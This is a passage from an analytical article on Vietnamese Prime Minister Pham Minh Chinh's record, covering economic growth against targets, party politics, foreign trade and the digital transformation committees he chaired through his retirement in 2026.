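| 2023 | About 6.5% | 5.05% |
| 2024 | 6–6.5% | 7.09% |
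| 2025 | 6.5–7%, then at least 8% | 8.02% |
| 2021–2025 average | 6.5–7% | About 6.3% |

*Vietnam GDP grows 7.09% in 2024, above parliament target* (Tri, 2025) gives the growth figures up to 2024, except for the revision, which is from VnExpress' *Vietnam reports 8.02% GDP growth in 2025*. VOVWORLD's *National Assembly sets GDP growth target of 6% for 2021* gives the 2021 target, which predates Chinh's government. VCCI News' *Toward GDP Growth of 6-6.5% in 2022* (2022) gives the 2022 and five-year targets.

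Growth beat the Assembly's target in three years out of five, but the five-year average fell short. The official average, reported in The Investor's *Vietnam's economic growth hits 8.02% in 2025, GDP per capita $5,026*, is slightly above the 6.2% of the previous five years. The yearly rates in the table average 6.2%, so the official figure may include later revisions. VietNamNet's *Weathering the perfect storm* instead cites the average of more than 7% from 2022 to 2025. That average is generous because it leaves out 2021, the worst year, and some of the growth in 2022 was recovery from it.

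The OECD attributes the 2023 slowdown to weak world trade, trouble in the property market and the October 2022 failure of Saigon Commercial Bank, the country's fifth largest.

In February 2025 the Assembly raised the year's growth target to at least 8% at the government's request (Thai (2025), *Vietnam's 2025 GDP growth target lifted to 'at least 8%'*). Chinh later approved a finance ministry scenario of 8.3–8.5% (VietnamPlus, *Vietnam takes steps to realise 8.3–8.5% growth target in 2025*). The economy met the Assembly's target but missed the higher one he had approved. In November he told his cabinet that foreign investment, exports and consumption were falling short of expectations (Bloomberg (2025), *Vietnam PM Says 4Q GDP Must Expand 8.4% to Meet Growth Goal*).

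The IMF (2025) attributed the 7.5% growth in the first half of 2025 to faster lending, large one-off government spending and exporters shipping goods early to get ahead of American tariffs. None of these can continue for long at the same rate. Nguyen Khac Giang, another ISEAS analyst, warned in Asialink's *Banker in the hot seat* (2026) that credit had passed 145% of GDP, three times the level in countries with similar risk ratings.

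Hai Hong Nguyen was right about the $5,000 goal by the official figures, which put GDP per head at $5,026 in 2025. FocusEconomics puts it at $4,829, still within the five-year plan's range of $4,700–5,000, as summarised in ADB's *The Five-Year Socio-Economic Development Plan 2021-2025 (Viet Nam)*. But the goal was much easier to reach than he suggested. He started from $2,750 in 2020, which would have required a rise of 82%, whereas FocusEconomics' figures show a rise of 36%, from $3,543 in 2020. His starting figure apparently came from an older series, before Vietnam's statisticians revised GDP upwards. The IMF forecast he cited was too high, although he had allowed for disruptions like the Delta wave.

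### What Chinh could decide

A Vietnamese prime minister directs the government's work, appoints deputy ministers and can annul unlawful decisions by ministers and provincial chairmen. The Assembly must approve his choice of ministers, and the constitution requires the government to decide by majority vote. By 2025 Chinh was also secretary of the Government Party Committee, the party's organisation inside the government. *Khát vọng, bản lĩnh, trí tuệ*, an article he wrote for the committee's first congress, lists both of his titles. He was therefore responsible to the party for carrying out its policies and to the Assembly for running the state.

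Chinh pushed hardest on infrastructure. Le Hong Hiep wrote in *Race for Vietnam's Top Job*, a 2024 Fulcrum commentary, that Chinh had strengthened his political standing by attracting investment and driving growth, especially through infrastructure. State infrastructure spending rose 27% in 2025 and was budgeted to rise a further 34% in 2026, according to figures from The Economist quoted in CFR's *At Vietnam's Party Congress, To Lam Entrenches Repression and Targets Growth* (2026). The new international airport near Ho Chi Minh City, an older project, received its first flight on 19 December 2025. Hundreds of other projects received official approval that month, including a 135,000-seat stadium and a $32 billion road scheme along the Red River.

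CFR, an American foreign policy institute, doubts that this infrastructure spending will pay off, and compares it with China's spending on infrastructure that turned out to have little use. It is too early to judge projects that have barely started. Spending totals are a poor guide to what Chinh achieved because they don't measure traffic or value for money.

The boldest reforms of these years came from To Lam, who became party leader in August 2024 after Trong's death. Lam cut the number of provinces from 63 to 34, merged ministries and eliminated more than 100,000 public jobs. The party also adopted Resolution 68, which offers private firms tax breaks and less bureaucracy. Chinh, who had tried merging party and state offices on a small scale in Quang Ninh, led the government that had to carry out these changes.

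Le Hong Hiep's forecast of bolder reform therefore came true late and for a different reason. Before 2024 many officials avoided big decisions because they feared being investigated later. In Fulcrum's *To Lam's Consolidation of Power* (2026), Le Hong Hiep argued that stalled projects started moving again once Lam was in charge and could protect the people who approved them. If he is right, this protection also explains some of the investment behind the 2025 growth figure, which weakens the case for crediting that growth to Chinh.

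The target of at least 10% growth a year from 2026 shows how the two offices overlapped. Chinh presented it to the Assembly in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Vietnam Targets 10% Growth Next Year Despite Trade Pressures* (2025), and Lam personally backed it at the congress in January 2026. CFR calls the target "almost unthinkable", noting that China averaged about 9% in its best decades.

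### The United States and China

Party leaders also handled the most important moments in foreign policy. Trong received President Joe Biden in September 2023, when Vietnam and the United States raised their relations to a comprehensive strategic partnership, Hanoi's highest diplomatic tier. He hosted Xi Jinping three months later. In his July 2021 speech, Chinh had repeated the party's existing commitments to keep an independent foreign policy and to settle territorial disputes peacefully under international law.

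Trade was the hardest test. In 2025 President Donald Trump set a 46% tariff on Vietnamese goods, then announced a cut to 20% after a telephone call with Lam. Goods "transshipped" through Vietnam still face a 40% tariff, which is aimed at Chinese manufacturers avoiding American tariffs. CFR notes that the United States had not made clear what counts as transshipment and that this uncertainty was deterring some investors. The 20% rate was close to those for Indonesia and Thailand, so Vietnam avoided the worst outcome but did not win a special deal.

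This record gives little support to fears, dating back to the special economic zones, that Chinh would lean towards China. According to Nguyen Khac Giang, both powers were pressing Hanoi for clearer alignment by the time Chinh left office, which suggests that neither had got it.

### Corruption and dissent

Strangio was right that the anti-corruption campaign would continue, and it probably reached further than he expected. In January 2023 the Assembly removed two of Chinh's deputy prime ministers, Pham Binh Minh and Vu Duc Dam, amid bribery investigations into repatriation flights and Covid test kits. Thayer had expected Chinh to rely on deputies like them. Phuc resigned as president the same month, his successor Vo Van Thuong left in March 2024, and Hue resigned as Assembly chairman soon afterwards. Chinh was the only one of the four leaders chosen in 2021 to complete the term.

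Trong, not Chinh, led the anti-corruption campaign, and Lam carried it out as minister of public security until 2024. Chinh was formally Lam's superior in the government, but the ministry answered first to the party. According to CFR, Vietnam had become more corrupt in recent years by Transparency International's measure, despite the prosecutions. That index measures perceptions of corruption, which a run of scandals can worsen even when enforcement improves.

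The campaign also touched Chinh himself. Le Hong Hiep wrote in 2024 that allegations about Chinh's personal ties to Nguyen Thi Thanh Nhan, a businesswoman whom courts had convicted in absentia over bid rigging and bribery, might hurt his prospects. Hiep did not report any charge or official finding against Chinh.

Repression also continued. In December 2021 a Hanoi court sentenced the journalist Pham Doan Trang, whom police had arrested before Chinh took office, to nine years in prison for anti-state propaganda. CFR judges that Vietnam became more repressive as Lam gained power, with surveillance and internet controls modelled on China's. Strangio had based his forecast on the choice of a security official as prime minister. The outcome fits, but Lam and his ministry explain it better than Chinh does, and there is no sign that Chinh tried to restrain them. Strangio was wrong to expect no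 major political break, because by 2026 Lam had replaced collective leadership with something close to one-man rule.

### Candidate, former prime minister, pensioner

In May 2024 Chinh was one of four plausible successors to Trong, along with Lam, the new Assembly chairman Tran Thanh Man and Luong Cuong, who ran the party's Secretariat. Le Hong Hiep counted Chinh among the winners of the turmoil because his main rivals, above all Hue, had fallen. His disadvantages were the Nhan allegations, his age and his years in the security ministry, since no one with a police background had ever led the party. But Lam, who had the same police background and is a year older, became party leader three months later, so neither age nor a police background can have been decisive.

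The Central Committee elected at the 14th Congress in January 2026 did not include Chinh, as Bloomberg's *Vietnam's politburo signals key winners after party congress* (2026) reported. He was 67 and would have needed an exemption from the age limit, like the one Lam received at 68. Chinh seems to have retired in the ordinary way after losing the chance of a higher post. He stayed on as prime minister for more than ten weeks, and the party later described him and others leaving with him as members who had not been re-elected, without mentioning discipline.

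All Assembly members present voted to elect Le Minh Hung on 7 April, according to Thai (2026), in *Le Minh Hung elected as Vietnam's Prime Minister*. Like Chinh, Hung came from the Central Organization Commission and had never been a deputy prime minister, but he had economic experience as governor of the central bank from 2016 to 2020. Nguyen Khac Giang thought Hung had a thinner political network than Chinh, who had spent decades building one, but a useful connection to Lam, who had once worked under Hung's father at the security ministry. The two appointments suggest that the commission, which handles party personnel, has become a route to the premiership, though two cases are limited evidence.

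Thai wrote in April that Chinh had retired, but the formal decision came nearly eight months later. Lam handed it to him at a ceremony in Hanoi on 23 November 2026, according to *Tổng Bí thư, Chủ tịch nước Tô Lâm trao quyết định* (2026) in the government's online newspaper, Báo Điện tử Chính phủ. Cuong and six of Chinh's former deputy prime ministers also received their retirement decisions there. Chinh said he was confident Vietnam would meet and exceed its targets under Lam's leadership, according to VietNamNet's *Top leader presents retirement decisions to senior officials* (2026). Chinh's retirement took effect on 1 December.

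## The digital transformation committees he chaired

From September 2021 until he left office, Chinh chaired two committees that coordinated Vietnam's digital transformation, the government's term for moving public services, the economy and daily life onto digital systems. The second replaced the first in March 2025. Both were steering committees, in which ministers and officials serve part-time under a senior chair and coordinate work across ministries. His government managed its Covid response through the same kind of committee.

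### What the committee could do

Chinh set up the first committee on 24 September 2021 by signing the Prime Minister of Vietnam's *Decision No. 1619/QD-TTg* (2021). The decision turned the National Committee on E-Government into the National Committee on Digital Transformation, with the prime minister as chairman. The new committee had 16 members, according to the Ministry of Information and Communications' *Prime Minister assumes Chairmanship of National Committee on Digital Transformation* (2021). Its vice chairmen were Deputy Prime Minister Vu Duc Dam and the communications minister, Nguyen Manh Hung. The other members were eleven ministers, the governor of the central bank and a deputy communications minister. VGP's *Members of National Committee on Digital Transformation named* (2021) lists To Lam, then minister of public security, as a member. The ministries of defence, justice and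 transport had no seat on the committee and sent officials only to its supporting working group.

The committee could propose policies, comment on other bodies' plans, coordinate programmes that involved several ministries, and inspect progress. The decision gave it no power to make rules or overrule a minister, and the communications ministry's budget covered its running costs. Chinh issued binding orders in his capacity as prime minister. In the first half of 2024 he issued five decisions, three directives and three official dispatches on digital transformation. So the committee's authority depended mostly on who chaired it, and it was probably most useful for making ministers report to him regularly in front of their colleagues.

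The communications minister led the working group that did the preparation, and submitted the committee's plans and rules to Chinh for approval. Besides officials and outside experts, the group included people from four companies: the military-owned Viettel, the state-owned VNPT and Vietnam Post, and the private firm FPT. The government needed their technical knowledge, but the companies also stood to gain from the policies they were helping to write. At the committee's first meeting, Nguyen Manh Hung said that state spending would create a market for digital technology firms.

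Decision 1619 also required every ministry and province to have a matching committee under its own minister or chairman. According to VietNamNet, Nguyen Manh Hung's reasoning was that an organisation can leave new software to its head of IT, but only its leader can change how the whole organisation works. He called digital transformation "an institutional revolution rather than a technological one".

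### Targets and meetings, 2021–2025

The committee first met on 30 November 2021. The draft plan for 2022 included 18 of the 53 targets in the national digital programme and the e-government strategy. By the end of that year, the government wanted 80% of public services online, half of all applications processed online and all case files digitised, according to VietNamNet. It also wanted 85% of the population to have a smartphone. By the committee's third meeting, on 8 August 2022, 70.91% of adults owned one, VOV World (2022) reported.

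At the second meeting in April, Chinh announced that 10 October would be National Digital Transformation Day, according to Doanh nghiệp Hội nhập's *Digital transformation has a great impact on entire population* (2022). Its purposes included speeding up the programme's delivery and raising public awareness of it.

By the ninth meeting, on 10 July 2024, 43 of the 53 services the government classed as essential were online, VietnamPlus reported. Chinh listed weaknesses in the law, digital infrastructure, information security and the quality of online services. He set targets for 2025: all public services online, half of adults using them, and 90% of users satisfied.

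At its tenth meeting, on 6 February 2025, the committee reviewed the previous year. It had completed 44 of its 63 tasks for 2024, according to VietNamNet (2025). Chinh said that some ministries and provinces had been slow, that administrative procedures were not getting simpler fast enough, and that the government lacked skilled staff. He ordered all hospitals to adopt electronic medical records by September 2025 and all officials to do their administrative work digitally by the end of the year.

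Chinh was fairly open about these problems, but he was better at setting deadlines than at getting ministries and provinces to meet them. Two months after the hospital deadline, 66.7% of hospitals had electronic records. The 2022 plan set a target of 80% for online services that year, and in November 2025 the government was still aiming for at least 80% by the end of 2025. The later target was for services delivered entirely online, which may be a stricter test, but it was still below the 100% that Chinh had asked for in July 2024.

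### Project 06 and the Ministry of Public Security

Project 06 is the government programme that uses the national population database for electronic identity and online public services. It covers 2022–2025, with aims reaching to 2030. The Ministry of Public Security finished building the database in July 2021, and the programme adds three things to it:

- a chip-based identity card for each eligible citizen;
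- an electronic identity account, which people use through an app called VNeID;
- links to other agencies' records, so that an office can confirm who someone is and reuse data the state already holds.

At the committee's first meeting, To Lam reported that the ministry had already used the database to verify social insurance records for more than 35 million people. By February 2025 the state had activated over 60 million electronic identity accounts, and VNeID offered 40 services, up from 13 in 2023. Banks had checked the biometric data of 56.8 million customers. The government put the savings from 25 of the online services at 3.5 trillion dong a year, or about $140 million, though VietnamPlus does not explain how the government calculated this.

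Project 06 completed 88% of its tasks in 2024 (244 of 276), compared with 70% for the committee's own plan. One likely reason for the gap is that a single powerful ministry controlled both the database and the identity system, while the committee's other tasks depended on many ministries sharing data. Chinh was still complaining about fragmented data sharing in November 2025.

The same arrangement gives the police a central place in daily life. By late 2025 VNeID had about 1.5 million visits a day, and the state was using it to pay benefits and disaster aid. It had also collected 5.4 million public comments on the draft documents for the 14th Congress, and Chinh asked the ministry to add tools for elections. Because the ministry that runs the app also investigates dissidents, there is reason to doubt how frank the comments were, though this is not evidence that the police misused them.

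### Resolution 57 and the second committee

On 22 December 2024 the Politburo adopted Resolution 57, which made science, technology, innovation and digital transformation national priorities. According to VGP's *Central Steering Committee for Science and Technology Development, Innovation and Digital Transformation* (2025), its targets included:

- a place in the world's top 50 and Southeast Asia's top three for digital competitiveness and e-government;
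- a place in Southeast Asia's top three for artificial intelligence (AI) research and development;
- a digital economy worth at least 30% of GDP;
- high-tech goods making up at least half of exports.

The party then created its own committee to oversee this work. To Lam, by then party leader, headed it, and Chinh was one of five deputy heads. VietnamPlus' *Central steering committee for sci-tech development, innovation, digital transformation set up* (2025) reports that the Politburo set up the 19-member committee on 10 January 2025. The new committee could direct party bodies to punish organisations and members who delayed or obstructed the work, a power that Chinh's committee did not have. From then on, Chinh was responsible for carrying out the direction Lam set.

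At the February meeting Chinh called for merging the government's separate committees on digital transformation and administrative reform. On 13 March 2025 he signed the decision creating the Government Steering Committee for science, technology, innovation, digital transformation and Project 06, with himself as head. VietnamPlus' *Government steering committee set up to drive Vietnam’s sci-tech, innovation development* describes three subcommittees, led by the minister of public security (Project 06), the science minister (science and digital transformation) and the home affairs minister (administrative reform). The committee's main duties included coordinating the government's programme for Resolution 57, and the Ministry of Science and Technology ran its daily business.

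Local governments again set up matching committees. In Hanoi, the city chairman led a 27-member committee, according to the Hanoi city government's *Hanoi sets up Steering Committee on science and technology development* (2025).

At the new committee's third meeting, on 20 July 2025, Chinh said that results still fell short of what the country needed, the People's Army Newspaper reported. Ministries and provinces had by then completed 76 of the 106 tasks in the Resolution 57 programme, according to Báo Quốc tế's *Notable achievements in sci-tech and digital transformation in H1 2025* (2025). At the fifth meeting, on 15 November, he announced that about $3.8 billion of the 2026 state budget would go to the committee's priorities. The government had added about $1 billion for them in 2025.

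| Reported in | Tasks | Completed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Committee's plan for 2024 | 44 | 63 | 70% |
| February 2025 | Project 06 in 2024 | 244 | 276 | 88% |
| July 2025 | Government programme for Resolution 57 | 76 | 106 | 72% |
| November 2025 | Work of ministries and provinces under Resolution 57 | 370 | 944 | 39% |

The November figure comes from a much longer list, so it does not mean that work had gone backwards. VietNamNet (2025) gives the official on-time rate as 67%, which is too generous, because the 370 completed tasks and the 176 on schedule add up to only 58% of the total. Such counts also treat writing a circular and building a national database as one task each.

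The obstacles Chinh named that day included poor coordination between ministries and officials' fear of being held accountable. He had been chairing a steering committee on this subject for four years, and the main purpose of such a committee was coordination. His remedy was closer monitoring, with performance indicators the government could follow in real time. In March 2026 he told ministries to update a central monitoring system and report to him before the 25th of each month.

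### How far the results hold up

Some official figures conflict. In July 2025 the government described 5G service as "deployed nationwide", but in November the network covered 39.5% of the population. "Nationwide" may have meant that every province had some service.

The growth figure for the technology industry is also doubtful. The government reported revenue of $152 billion for 2024, then more than $165 billion for the first ten months of 2025, up 52.4% from the same months of 2024. That would put the first ten months of 2024 at about $108 billion and leave $44 billion for November and December, double the earlier monthly rate. More likely, the government changed what it counted. Exports of digital products came to $142 billion in those ten months of 2025, so the revenue came much more from factories than from digital government.

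The United Nations' e-government index, which ranks 193 countries every two years, is a better check. It averages scores for telecommunications, online services and human capital, which is mainly education. The scores and ranks below come from the United Nations' *Viet Nam*.

| Measure | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-government rank | 88 | 86 | 86 | 71 |
| Overall score | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.679 | 0.771 |
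| Telecommunications | 0.389 | 0.669 | 0.697 | 0.878 |
| Online services | 0.736 | 0.653 | 0.648 | 0.708 |
| Human capital | 0.654 | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.727 |
| E-participation rank | 72 | 70 | 72 | 72 |

Vietnam rose 15 places in the UN's e-government ranking between 2022 and 2024, and Chinh's government cited the new rank as a success. About two-thirds of the gain in the overall score came from telecommunications and about a fifth from online services, the part most directly under the committee's control. The online services score was still lower than in 2018, though the UN changes its questions between editions, so comparisons over six years are rough. Vietnam's rank for e-participation, which covers how governments inform and consult people online, did not change.

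The share of surveyed Vietnamese citizens with internet access at home rose from 31% in 2016 to nearly 80% in 2023, according to UNDP's *E-governance performance in 2023 and the need to close the digital divide*. But the score for how well local authorities respond to people online stayed low from 2020 to 2023.

Access therefore improved under the first committee, and the services themselves improved less. Telecommunications companies and earlier governments deserve part of the credit for the better access. Neither source covers the second committee's work, which began in 2025. Vietnam ranked fifth of 11 Southeast Asian countries in the 2024 UN index (VietnamPlus, 2024), so it was still well short of Resolution 57's targets.

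### Artificial intelligence

Chinh treated AI mainly as a source of growth. At the meeting on 15 November 2025 he said that science, innovation and digital transformation must be the basis for restructuring the economy, with data and AI as "core drivers", in the words of a state news agency report carried by the People's Army Newspaper (2025). He had spent more than a decade in economic and technological intelligence, but on the committee he discussed AI in terms of investment, skills and industry.

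On 14 March 2025, the day after he created the second committee, he asked foreign partners at a policy forum to help Vietnam develop AI and semiconductors, the chips that AI systems run on. He called the country's institutions the "bottleneck of bottlenecks" and the "breakthrough of breakthroughs", meaning that laws and procedures were the biggest obstacle to these industries and that changing them would help the most. His government promised to cut at least 30% of burdensome administrative procedures.

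In July 2025 Chinh ordered a working group to help Vietnamese firms find and buy foreign technology companies with valuable intellectual property, and set a goal of attracting at least 100 leading experts through special terms. In November he said AI was among the fields short of skilled people. By then, several AI data centres were under way and leading universities had added AI to their courses.

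He chaired the committee, probably for the last time, on 28 March 2026, ten days before his successor's election. Vietnam Economic News' *Prime Minister calls for strategic technology push to drive double-digit growth* (2026) reports that he wanted better policies to attract large technology companies, especially in semiconductors and AI. Construction of the country's first chip factory had begun. He said strategic technology should follow a principle of "keeping pace, moving in step, and moving ahead". He also admitted that results were modest and that digital transformation was still at an early stage, four and a half years after he took charge of it.

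The risks Chinh raised at these meetings were mostly to data and networks. In November 2025 he said the state must guarantee privacy and cybersecurity at all times. In March 2026 he ordered measures against cyberattacks, misinformation and the illegal trade in personal data. These dangers overlap with those of AI, but he presented them as problems of the internet in general.

His government did more about AI risk through legislation than through the committee. It sent a large package of technology bills to the National Assembly's autumn 2025 session, and in December the Assembly passed Vietnam's first law devoted to AI, which sets stricter duties for systems that pose greater risks. On the committee, Chinh spoke far more about growth than risk. His views on AI ethics and international rules are hard to judge from state news summaries of meetings about deadlines and budgets.

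Vietnam came 37th of 70 economies in a 2026 world ranking of digital and AI competitiveness, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Việt Nam xếp thứ 37 thế giới về năng lực cạnh tranh* (2026). It was third of the six Southeast Asian economies ranked. This nominally meets Resolution 57's target of a top-50 place in digital competitiveness, but that target is not demanding in a list of 70. Vietnam had not officially taken part before, so the ranking cannot show whether the country improved under Chinh.

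### The handover to Le Minh Hung

Le Minh Hung took over the government committee on 24 April 2026, a little over two weeks after becoming prime minister. He kept its scope but moved its daily management from the science ministry to the Ministry of Public Security, according to index.vn (2026). Nguyen Van Long, a deputy minister of public security, became head of its support team. The Ministry of Public Security's *Efforts to accelerate scientific and technological development, innovation, digital transformation* (2026) confirms both roles. The ministry's record on Project 06 and To Lam's background in the ministry may have influenced the choice.

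At his first meeting as head, on 11 May, Hung complained that many tasks were late and that policies were fragmented and overlapping, VietnamPlus reported. Chinh had made nearly the same complaints six weeks earlier, so the problems did not depend on who was chair.

Lam led the party's committee for a few more months, with Hung as a deputy head, as Chinh had been. On 30 July 2026, Lam chaired a meeting at which the Politburo announced that Hung would replace him. The Ministry of Public Security's *Personnel of Central Steering Committee on Development of Science, Technology, Innovation* (2026) lists 31 members, with the minister of public security, Luong Tam Quang, as standing deputy head. Hung led both committees within four months of taking office, whereas Chinh had led only the government's.
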